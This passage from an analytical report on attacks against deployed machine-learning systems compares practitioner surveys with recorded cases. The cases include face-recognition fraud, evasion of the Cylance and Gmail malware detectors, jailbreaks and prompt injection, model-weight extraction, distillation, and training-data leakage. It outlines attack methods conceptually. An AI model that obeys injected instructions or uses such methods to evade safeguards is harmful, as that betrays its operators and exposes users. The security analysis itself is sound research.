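A company has reasons to rank privacy and theft high even if nobody has ever attacked its models, and one of them is data protection law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must usually report a breach of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, even if an employee caused it by mistake. At least three of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants brought up the regulation before the interviewers had mentioned privacy. In the larger survey, some respondents cited it as a reason to fear membership inference, and others named HIPAA, the US law on health records.

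The law seems to draw attention to stored data more than to models. Boenisch and colleagues asked 64 practitioners in EU countries how the GDPR had changed their work with machine learning. Most reported little or no change. Those who described changes mainly mentioned safer storage, anonymization, collecting less data and more documentation. Practitioners who handled personal data were not clearly more aware of attacks on models than those who didn't, and privacy techniques for machine learning were among the least known defences. Law can therefore help explain why executives feared data leaks, and why regulatory compliance came second in one of the later surveys. It explains fear of membership inference or model inversion less well, and those two attacks together got only seven picks in 2020.

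Trade secret law creates a similar pressure. A court will usually protect a company's secret only if the company took reasonable steps to keep it, so a business that treats its model as a secret has to guard it even if it knows of no one trying to steal it. A large retailer told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it ran a proprietary algorithm and would worry if someone could reverse-engineer it. The model's value was enough to cause this concern, and the retailer cited no known attack.

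Existing budgets and teams also favour familiar threats. A company with a security department already has the staff and tools to act on phishing, but protecting a model may need people it doesn't employ. The defence contractor's data scientist in Mink and colleagues' interviews estimated that this would take three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. Others had no time, or worked on financial models where any loss of accuracy would cost money. One described the security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. Several said that protecting models was somebody else's job, and Boenisch and colleagues found companies of all sizes where nobody was responsible for it. None of these researchers compared rankings between companies with different budgets, so the effect on the ranking is an inference. It seems likely, though, that people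 will seldom consider a threat the main one if nobody is responsible for handling it.

Relying on suppliers can lower an organization's ranking of supply chain risk as well as raise it. One organization in the Microsoft interviews rented its machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A participant in Boenisch and colleagues' survey said the GDPR's effect on their work was that they had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. Organizations that trusted their suppliers this much had little reason to name the supply chain as their biggest worry, which may help explain why none did in 2020. Such trust can fall quickly after a well-publicized failure, like the Log4J flaw that came up in the 2022 survey.

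### A ranking can be ill-informed and correct

Even if publicity, law and unfamiliarity shaped the ranking, it could still be right. Bieringer and colleagues documented a good deal of confusion, but they allow that their participants' lack of concern may mean harmful attacks on models were still rare. Practitioners might have been unfamiliar with perturbation attacks because they had never needed to learn about them. Some also gave good reasons for their lack of concern. One participant in the 2022 survey dismissed backdoors because they came at a "higher cost to an attacker than efficient traditional attacks", which is close to the argument Apruzzese and colleagues make at length.

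Legal and commercial pressures are also part of the risk. If a leak of patient records brings a fine and a fooled image classifier doesn't, the leak is worse for the company, all else being equal. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would affect an organization most, so an organization that thought first of regulators and competitors was answering the question properly. This defence of the ranking works well for privacy and theft, but not for poisoning, which came first although no comparable law covered it.

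The 40 knowledgeable participants were more concerned than the others, but they were no more likely to report that someone had circumvented their AI systems, and they did not consider a future attack more likely. Their additional concern probably came from studying possible attacks rather than seeing real ones. They may have understood a real danger that others had missed, or they may have overrated the subject they had studied.

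These arguments support the ranking's conclusion, but they don't make the ranking good evidence for it. A company that doesn't monitor its models and has never heard of perturbation attacks would rank them low however often criminals used them, so its answer doesn't show how common they are. The answers of the few organizations with working knowledge should count for more, but Siva Kumar and colleagues don't report those separately.

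A company that ranks a risk low for a mistaken reason, even if the ranking is correct, may also fail to notice when the risk grows. The participant who believed that adversarial examples required access to internal systems might have been correct that nobody would attack his company. If the company later sold a fraud detector through the same public interface, attackers would have a motive, but he would still consider the system safe.

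## Whether attackers evade deployed models, and by what methods

Recorded cases are better evidence of what attackers do than surveys, which show what practitioners believe about attacks. For evasion, these cases bear on three separate questions: whether attackers fool deployed models at all, whether they compute their inputs from gradients, and whether they keep their changes small. A spammer who rewords a message by hand evades a filter without any gradient, so the remark that real attackers don't compute gradients could be true even if criminals fooled models every day. An attacker can also use gradients to make a change that everybody notices.

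### Criminals who fooled a model

Criminals fool deployed models, and some have done so for decades. Phishers blur logos and leave out company names, as they did on the pages that confused the commercial phishing detector. Malware authors encrypt or rewrite their programs so that each copy looks different to a scanner. According to Raff and colleagues, ready-made "packing" tools, which hide a program's contents, get past modern antivirus products more easily than any computed attack. These attacks harm the people who open the messages or files, but public accounts rarely connect a particular loss to a particular filter's mistake.

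Frauds against face recognition are easier to trace. One appears in ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Two people in China bought identity details and high-resolution face photographs on a black market, then used software to turn the photographs into videos of blinking faces. They fed the videos to the face recognition service of Shanghai's tax office through a program that imitated a phone's camera. After passing the check as other people, the pair sent out invoices for a shell company. MITRE (2023) put the losses at more than $77 million. According to the ATLAS entry, the invoices went to supposed clients, but Raff and colleagues write that the attackers invoiced the government.

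MITRE called this an "adversarial attack", which is fair if the term covers evasion of any kind. But the attackers submitted a fabricated video, not a slightly altered image. The face matcher may have given the right answer, since the video did show the person whose identity they had stolen. The system failed to check that a live person was in front of the camera.

A man got fake driving licences past ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies, and claimed unemployment benefits in California. ID.me's system checks a photograph of an identity document and then compares the face on it with a selfie, according to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries. *ID.me accepted false drivers licenses and faked face scans* reports that federal prosecutors described a $2.5 million scheme. A less detailed account, *Bypassing ID.me AI identity Verification*, gives a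 figure of over $3.4 million from 180 claims and adds that the man used wigs and was sentenced to nearly seven years.

Such attempts may have been common. In talking points for US states, ID.me reported masks on 2 to 2.5% of all claims in November and December 2020. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the company was defending its own product and could count only the masks it noticed. The Shanghai method also worked in at least one later test, when staff of the biometrics company iProov used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to complete an identity check under a false name in a test environment (Mitchell, 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*).

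None of these accounts describes anyone computing a perturbation, and none of the fraudsters had an original image they needed to stay close to.

### The cases that people call real attacks

Raff and colleagues reviewed cases that others had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from ATLAS. To count as real by their standard, an attack had to happen to an organization that didn't want it, and the attacker had to intend harm. They dropped cases without a second detailed source and cases in which people did everything by hand, such as the Tay episode. That left eight. They then looked for reasons why each attack posed a limited risk:

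- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- Success would not have given a real attacker what they wanted.
- Defences outside machine learning could have largely prevented it.
- Researchers tried the attack only in an academic setting, without a full system around the model.
- Researchers attacked a realistic or live system, but without malice.
- An outsider reported the weakness to the owner, who acted on it.

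Three of the eight cases concern copied models, copied search results or leaked data. The other five are evasion:

| Target | Method | Why the risk was limited, according to Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's malware detector | Text from trusted files added to malware | Outsiders reported it and the company responded |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | A copy of the filter, built from data that the product left in emails | Outsiders reported it, and other parts of the system still worked |
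| Shanghai tax office | Videos made from stolen photographs | Fingerprints or registration in person would have made it much harder |
| Face recognition | A printed pattern on a hat | Academic test; an obvious sticker draws attention to the wearer |
| Voice recognition | A computed sound played while an impostor speaks | Academic test; the system could accept only registered phones |

Only the tax fraud was the work of criminals. The hat and the voice attack, the two that look most like the perturbation attacks in research papers, never left the laboratory. (Raff and colleagues list the hat under poisoning and the voice attack under model theft, although both fool a finished model at the time of use, so their totals for each type of attack need care.)

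The review is good evidence that the supposed real-world cases of computed evasion were mostly demonstrations. It is weak evidence of how often attackers evade models, because it left out attacks done entirely by hand, which is how most phishers seem to work. The last reason on the list is also weaker than the others, because a flaw that an outsider reports is real until the owner fixes it, and a criminal might have found it first.

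ATLAS has since started to rate techniques by the evidence that anyone has used them. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. By November 2025 the catalogue rated both evasion in general and changing an input by hand as realized. It rated three ways of computing an input as only demonstrated: using the model's weights, querying the model repeatedly, and carrying an attack over from a substitute model. PromptRiskDB's *White-Box Optimization*, a May 2026 copy of the ATLAS entry, still rated attacks that use the weights as demonstrated.

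These ratings are the most direct evidence here on whether criminals use gradients, and they support the view that criminals have rarely if ever done so. Like the phishing study, though, the catalogue may list some computed attacks as manual.

Another ATLAS case shows how an attacker might come to use gradients. PromptRiskDB describes an exercise in which testers attacked a Microsoft Azure service. They obtained the model and its data, computed evasive inputs offline, checked them against the live service, and then used them. A criminal who had the model and data might well have found a more profitable use for them.

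### Text from a video game

Two tests of commercial malware detectors show what evasion can achieve against a product in use. In the earlier one, published in July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network to score programs as malicious or harmless. Skylight's researchers did this without needing gradients. They had a copy of the product, as any customer could, read public talks and patents about it, and switched on its detailed logs, which showed how features of a file affected the score.

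The researchers noticed that the product strongly favoured files from one video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's programs on a list of trusted files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers copied strings (stretches of text inside a program) from the game's main file and added them to the end of malicious files. The malware still worked, but the product now scored it as harmless.

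Reported success rates range from 50% to 100%. Skylight's summary in the AI Incident Database gives 100% for the ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from a US security organization, gives the reported rate as about 85%, but Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Even the lowest figure is high for a method that unsophisticated attackers could apply to malware they already had.

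Loeb (2019) reports in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight did not tell Cylance before publishing, so the product was exposed for about three days until Cylance issued a patch. Cylance disputed Skylight's claim that the bypass was "universal". It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features counted for too much, and removed the features that were easiest to exploit. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop these strings but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still let attackers evade the model. It advised companies to keep using other detection methods alongside the model.

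The attackers in this case could add as much text as they liked. Raff and colleagues point out that the attack repeats an old trick in which spammers add words that a spam filter associates with legitimate mail. They also treat the case as an exception to their advice against training robust models, because antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone can take a product apart, and because few other defences would have helped.

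### Thirteen bytes in a file

The other test did use gradients. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind attacked Gmail's malware scanning with the Gmail team's permission, and reported the results in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025).

Gmail first compares an attachment with known malware. If nothing matches, it identifies the file's type and passes the file to a scanner for that type, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow. Part of this routing depended on Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file to predict its type. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the scanner for malicious PDFs may never run on it.

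Google had published Magika's weights, and the researchers confirmed that Gmail used the same ones by sending files through it. They could therefore compute gradients directly. They looked for bytes that can change without breaking the file, such as those in comments, and used the gradients to choose which to change and how. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types, and with enough changes they succeeded every time.

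Fooling Magika was not enough to get malware through Gmail. Gmail seemed to send files with the extension ".pdf" to its PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, so the researchers removed the extension for their one test of the whole system. They also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed, and altered it to get past conventional file-type checks. Gmail delivered it to another account they controlled. The file opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems a victim might have had to restore the extension first.

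This is the strongest evidence against the argument that computing a perturbation is seldom the easiest route. Writing malware that hides from a specialized scanner takes skill and time, whereas a program can find the few bytes needed to misroute a file. The researchers argue that an attacker in this setting would do better with a computed attack than with simpler changes. Their case depends on Google having published the exact weights it used, and they accept that very few real attackers have used gradients to harm a live system.

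It gives much less support to the idea that attackers must keep their changes small. Nobody decides whether a file is malware by looking at its bytes, and a file that still does damage after 1,000 changes is still malware. The researchers counted the changed bytes to measure how easily the model failed and to compare defences.

Tests of defences also show how an attacker's access to the model affects success. When the attacker changed ten bytes, attacks computed on a single substitute model succeeded about 90% of the time. Training a new private model on similar data, with a different random start, cut that to 35%. But an attacker who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them recovered most of the lost success. Google instead adopted a defence that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the model. In tests, an attacker with large resources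 had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a millionth of a second per file. The defence fails if the attacker learns the key and the weights, and the defended model still makes mistakes when someone changes many bytes at random.

### Why intrusion detectors are harder to attack

Few owners publish the model they rely on for security, and network intrusion detectors are among the least accessible to outsiders. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) examines what an attacker would need to evade one. elShehaby and Matrawy also wrote *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

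The detector's model reads features that other software calculates from network traffic, such as the length of the longest packet or the time between packets. An outsider can alter the packets but not the features directly, and usually doesn't know which features the detector uses. Many features are linked. For example, an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Some features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. A change that would fool the model may also break the connection or disable the attack it was supposed to hide.

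Since outsiders can't query the detector, some papers assume an attacker who has broken in and can read its alerts. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an attacker could try different changes until one worked, without needing gradients.

They found three approaches in recent research that might work without inside access, and a drawback to each:

- An attacker can add random bytes to packets without knowing anything about the model. This sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect.
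- An attacker can watch indirect signs of how the detector reacts, such as response times. These also vary with network load, and collecting them takes long enough to risk discovery.
- An attacker can train a substitute model on similar traffic. The published version assumed access to half of the target's training data.

They also tested whether frequent retraining helps. They gave an attacker full access to three detectors they had built, and the attacks badly reduced the detectors' accuracy. After one day's retraining on new traffic, the old attacks had lost most of their effect and all three detectors exceeded 90% accuracy again, although their training data contained no attacks of this kind. But the attacker did not adapt, and the Gmail experiments suggest that one who trained several substitutes might have done better. Retraining probably protects intrusion detectors more than it would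 protect Magika, because outsiders have much less data for training substitute detectors.

Attackers thus usually can't get the gradients of this kind of system, but they may still be able to evade the detectors by other means. The protection also might not last. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the models to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their conventional security.

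### Attacks on language models

Language models have made evasion much more accessible, because an attacker can write the input in ordinary language. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are evasion in the broad sense, since both use an input to make the model do something its operator did not want.

Researchers have also computed such text. A word can't change by 1% as a pixel can, so Zou and colleagues' method uses the gradient only to suggest replacements, then tests a number of them, keeps the best, and repeats. The resulting text can make a chatbot ignore its rules, and text computed on one model sometimes works on others whose weights are secret. The Gmail researchers adapted this method to find a weakness in a malware scanner, replacing bytes instead of words.

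Most recorded jailbreaks and prompt injections, however, are text that people wrote, or that another language model wrote and revised. This is what we would expect if attackers prefer methods that take less effort. Anyone can type a request, rephrase it after a refusal and share a version that works, while computing a prompt requires a model with available weights, some expertise and a lot of computing time. Computed prompts also tend to look like nonsense, so a simple filter can sometimes catch them.

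A string of nonsense after a request is easy to notice, so the record is somewhat more informative here than it is for phishing pages. The evidence still has gaps, because attackers can adjust the computation to produce more readable text and companies see far more prompts than they publish.

The distinction between attacks written by hand and attacks computed by an algorithm is also less clear for language models than it was for images. When one language model rewrites a prompt 200 times until another model fails to refuse it, the process computes no gradient, but it is still an automated search for an input that makes a model fail. It resembles the query-based attacks in the research literature more than a spammer's guesses. If such tools become common, it will matter less whether real attackers compute gradients.

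The November 2025 ATLAS data rated both prompt injection and jailbreaking "demonstrated", one step below evasion in general. The jailbreaking rating was probably out of date, since users have openly exchanged such prompts for years. The prompt injection rating is a useful reminder that much of the public evidence at the time came from researchers and security testers. MITRE (2026) has since included prompt injection against organizations' chatbots among its first scenarios for rehearsing attacks on AI systems, with code that lets defenders try the same scenario on different models.

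### Whether prompt injection vindicates the research

Researchers who study evasion can fairly claim to have foreseen something like the attacks on chatbots. They had warned for years that whoever controls a model's input may be able to control its output, that attacks can carry over between models, and that a defence needs testing against attackers who know about it. All three warnings apply to chatbots. The researchers' methods are useful too, since the Gmail attack led to a fix in a live product.

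The norm bound is much harder to justify for prompt injection. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page has no original text to stay close to and can write a paragraph or a whole page. Often no person reads the text before the model does, so it doesn't have to look normal. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that researchers had concentrated on a limit that real attackers rarely face, and prompt injection fits that complaint closely.

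Prompt injection also exploits a different weakness. Small perturbations work because image classifiers react to changes that mean nothing to people. An assistant that obeys an instruction in a stranger's email has read the words correctly but followed the wrong person's instructions. Making a model ignore tiny changes to its input would not correct that mistake, because the injected text is a large and meaningful change. Training against small perturbations could at most help with computed strings of nonsense, the kind of attack that appears least often in the records.

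Prompt injection therefore supports both the study of evasion and the complaint about small perturbations. The organizations' low ranking of perturbation attacks still looks sound, but none of the 28 picked the attack closest to prompt injection on the 2020 list of eleven, which was reprogramming a model to do a task for the attacker. They had little reason to pick it, because few companies then had a model that took instructions in plain language.

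## Whether models were copied and private data taken, and by what route

In the 2020 Microsoft interviews, model extraction got six picks, and model inversion and membership inference, which reveal training data, together got seven. All three attacks work by querying a model and studying its answers. Outsiders have since obtained copies of valuable models, and AI services have leaked private data several times. Most of these losses involved none of the three attacks, although distillation, one way of copying a model, is close to the extraction attacks that researchers study.

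### Solving for a model's parameters

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how to copy a model by querying it. Companies such as Amazon and Google had begun to offer online services that trained models on customers' data, and some let the model's owner charge other people to query it. The owner could charge only as long as nobody else had a copy. But the services returned a confidence value with each answer, such as a 92.4% chance that a borrower will repay, and a few of these values were enough to reconstruct a simple model.

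The clearest case is logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. With two features, it computes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Here x₁ and x₂ are the features, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and b is a constant called the bias. An attacker who sees p can calculate s, which equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each answer gives one linear equation in three unknowns, w₁, w₂ and b. The table shows three queries to a model with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5, values the attacker doesn't know.

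| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | Log-odds | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b |

The query (0, 0) reveals the bias, 0.5. Subtracting it from the other log-odds gives w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The attacker now has the model and can compute its output for any input without paying for more queries. Rounding the answers to whole percentages would barely protect the model. The same arithmetic would then give a bias of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98, and the copy would disagree with the original only on borderline cases.

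A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker needs d + 1 queries to copy it, or 101 for a credit score based on 100 facts about the applicant. Tramèr and colleagues copied two logistic regressions on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries. On BigML, a smaller service, they copied two decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. A tree has no equation to solve, so they used the confidence value returned with each prediction to recognise which branch the query had reached. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and the slowest attack took 35 minutes.

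The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, so nobody lost anything. Attacks that used only the predicted category and ignored the confidence value still produced copies that matched many kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, but some needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### What this recovers from a language model

The same arithmetic can't recover the weights of a large network because its output is not a single weighted sum. Each layer's result passes through a nonlinear function before reaching the next layer, so each output depends on products of a huge number of unknown weights. Researchers have recovered the weights of some small networks whose nonlinear functions are made of straight-line segments. Such a network is linear between the points where its slope changes, so an attacker can locate those points by changing the input slightly and measuring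 how the output changes.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give five reasons why this fails on commercial language models:

- The input is text, which an attacker can't nudge by a tiny amount.
- The bends are usually smooth, without corners.
- The models contain components that the known methods can't handle.
- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers have solved.
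- Their answers come with limited precision.

They attacked the last layer instead, because it is still linear. This layer multiplies a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden size, by a table of weights to get one score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. A model might have 32,000 tokens but a hidden size of only 4,096, so every list of 32,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. The attacker collects score lists for random prompts until each new list is a mixture of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is the hidden size, and the same calculation recovers the last layer's weights, except for an unknown h × h matrix that scrambles them.

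The services showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but users could raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this option to push four tokens at a time into the visible top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and measured how each token's score differed from the reference token's.

With OpenAI's permission, researchers recovered the last layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The attacks needed up to 20 million and 40 million queries respectively, and were cheap only because each query cost almost nothing. The researchers estimated that recovering the last layer of one version of GPT-3.5 would cost about $2,000, but did not try it. OpenAI and Google changed their services afterwards.

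The last layer is a small part of a model, about 2% of the weights (131 million of 7 billion) in the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extract more than this layer, and they say that learning it has "no immediate practical consequences". The result shows that a determined customer can extract exact information from a commercial language model, but not enough to run a copy of it.

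Later work has found ways around some of the new restrictions. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on services that return only the probability of the token the model picked. The attacker sends prompts made of, for example, emoji and Braille, which make the model choose almost at random. Repeated sampling then reveals probabilities for the same large set of tokens under many prompts, and response times help the attacker estimate the number of layers. Across 32 open models, the estimate of the hidden size was off by 23% on average. For models with billions of parameters, the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

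Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, went further on a small model. They reconstructed its whole last layer, up to the same kind of scrambling, from the chosen tokens alone. Their method uses the tiny rounding errors that appear when a service adds a user's bonus to a token's score.

It is unclear how far services have restricted access to their models' token probabilities. Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers reveal only one probability per token, while *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 are still available for Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models.

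### Training an imitation

An attacker who can't solve for the weights can still send many inputs, collect the answers and train a new model on them. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed this kind of extraction in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. They found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour and examined in detail the 47 on image classifiers.

There are two ways to judge a copied model. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including mistakes. A competitor who wants a working product needs accuracy, while someone who wants to practise evasion on the copy needs fidelity. Many of the papers reported only one of these measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

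The experimental conditions were very different from commercial ones. In 38 of the 47 papers, researchers attacked models trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten categories. Most experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, far more than many deployed models allow. Attackers without real images usually needed millions of queries, more than 100 for each picture in the original training set, and Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that this approach would work on harder tasks.

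They also cite an attempt to imitate ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. The copies picked up its style but were much less accurate on facts. Other experiments had results more favourable to attackers. A copy that had to handle only some of a classifier's categories did better for the same number of queries. A company might want to copy only one ability of a rival's model, such as writing code, and might already have a good model of its own to improve.

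### Leaked weights and an insider

Stealing a model's weights avoids all of these difficulties, and the best-known case was a leak that involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, and anybody could download the complete models.

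As far as outsiders can tell, the leak did Meta little harm. Meta wasn't selling access to LLaMA, and in July 2023 it released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. A company that depends on selling access to its model would lose far more. The leak also made gradients easier to get. Zou and colleagues computed prompts that make chatbots ignore their rules, some of them using Vicuna, a model built from LLaMA's weights. But Vicuna's developers were academics who could have applied for the weights, so the leak alone does not explain that attack.

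Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He was discussing a senior job with a Chinese start-up at the time and later founded his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

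The documents described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. This information could help a rival train models, but prosecutors did not accuse the defendant of taking a trained model, so the case is stronger evidence of insider theft than of model weight theft.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret counts stand. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding must also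 pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports as $25,000. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that in October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, who was appealing his conviction.

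How much the theft hurt Google is uncertain. Ding's lawyer told the jury that for months his client had "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still succeeded, despite Google's large security department, because Ding was an employee with legitimate access. The experts who gave high priority to guarding model weights were preparing for a more serious theft of this kind.

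### Is distillation the theft that companies feared?

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using its Claude models to improve their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported the same month that it had stopped a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to a US congressional committee.

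These reports are the best public evidence that large-scale extraction happens, but they come from companies that say their competitors copied from them, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. On September 8, three US security agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026).

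Anthropic's figures come to about 670 exchanges per account. Research papers often propose limiting queries per customer, but a limit low enough to catch these accounts individually would also stop many honest customers. Academic researchers usually assume a single attacker, so they have written less about how to connect thousands of accounts that belong to one organization.

Defenders of the accused companies say distillation is ordinary, and Anthropic itself calls it a widely used and legitimate method. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts, the broken terms of service and the use from regions where it doesn't sell Claude. Fortune (2026) presented the dispute as partly about where standard industry practice begins. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks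 in July. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models, but distillation is not itself illegal.

People also disagree about how much distillation helped. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

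If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 900 times as many, so the exchanges could not have replaced the main stage of training. They could still have mattered a good deal in the final stages, when a model learns to reason and follow instructions, because those stages use far less data and depend on its quality. This rough calculation fits the view that distillation was one factor among several better than the view that it explains most of the progress, but it can't settle the matter.

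The organizations interviewed in 2020 were probably thinking of copying that resembles distillation in method but differs in effect. The retailer in the interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues feared reverse engineering, which would give a rival the same product. In the later survey by Grosse and colleagues, one practitioner worried that clients would reverse-engineer the company's models, and another that competitors would match its results "with minimum efforts". Distilling Claude instead produces a different model, which the distiller would mostly have built anyway, with some abilities acquired faster and more cheaply.

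Companies whose models are copied through distillation lose an advantage, which is the kind of harm these respondents described, so their fear of model theft was reasonable. Distillation also uses a method that researchers had studied. But the exact recovery of parameters that Tramèr and colleagues made famous has no publicly known victims, and the known victims of large-scale copying are a few companies with the most advanced models. There is little evidence that anyone tried to copy the models of a retailer or a bank in 2020. Where outsiders obtained an actual model, as with LLaMA, they downloaded it as a file.

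### What a model's answers reveal about people

Queries can also expose a model's training data. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) treats extracting such data as a form of model extraction, but the victims may be people who never dealt with the company that trained the model.

Membership inference, which guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data, looked strong in its first major test. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues (2017) used Google's and Amazon's services to train classifiers on 10,000 records of shopping habits. Half the records tested were in the training data, so blind guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their attack was typically right 94% of the time on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's.

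Membership inference attacks work much less well on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because developers train on so much text, and pass over it so few times, that no single document has much effect on the model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) tested a more powerful method, which compares the target model with many others that the attacker trains. In realistic settings, it ranked a training document above an unseen one less than 70% of the time.

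Even a fairly accurate attack reveals little when the data covers only a small share of the population. In an invented example, a hospital trains its model on the records of 100 people in a town of 100,000. An attack that flags 70% of those people and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else would correctly flag 70 people and wrongly flag about 30,000. An insurer trying to identify the patients would therefore learn almost nothing from a flag. The attack is more useful to someone who already suspects that a particular person's records were used.

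Researchers have had more success getting models to repeat memorized training text. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), they had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text and selected 1,800 passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Of these, 604 were copies of training text, and some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses.

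*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that the method also worked on a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT. When asked to repeat a single word forever, ChatGPT eventually stopped repeating it and sometimes began to reproduce training text. About $200 of queries produced more than 10,000 memorized passages, some containing people's contact details.

These experiments show a real weakness, but OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on public web pages, so a criminal could find the same phone numbers with a search engine. The danger would be greater for a model trained on private emails or medical notes. The New York Times used extracted text as evidence when it sued OpenAI in December 2023, submitting many passages in which GPT-4 had reproduced its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts.

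There seems to be no publicly documented case of a criminal harming someone through membership inference, model inversion or the extraction of memorized text. When Grosse and colleagues asked about membership inference, one participant reported seeing users send test comments to a company's models to learn which words set off the spam and abuse filters, but those users were preparing for evasion.

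### Leaks that did not need an attack on the model

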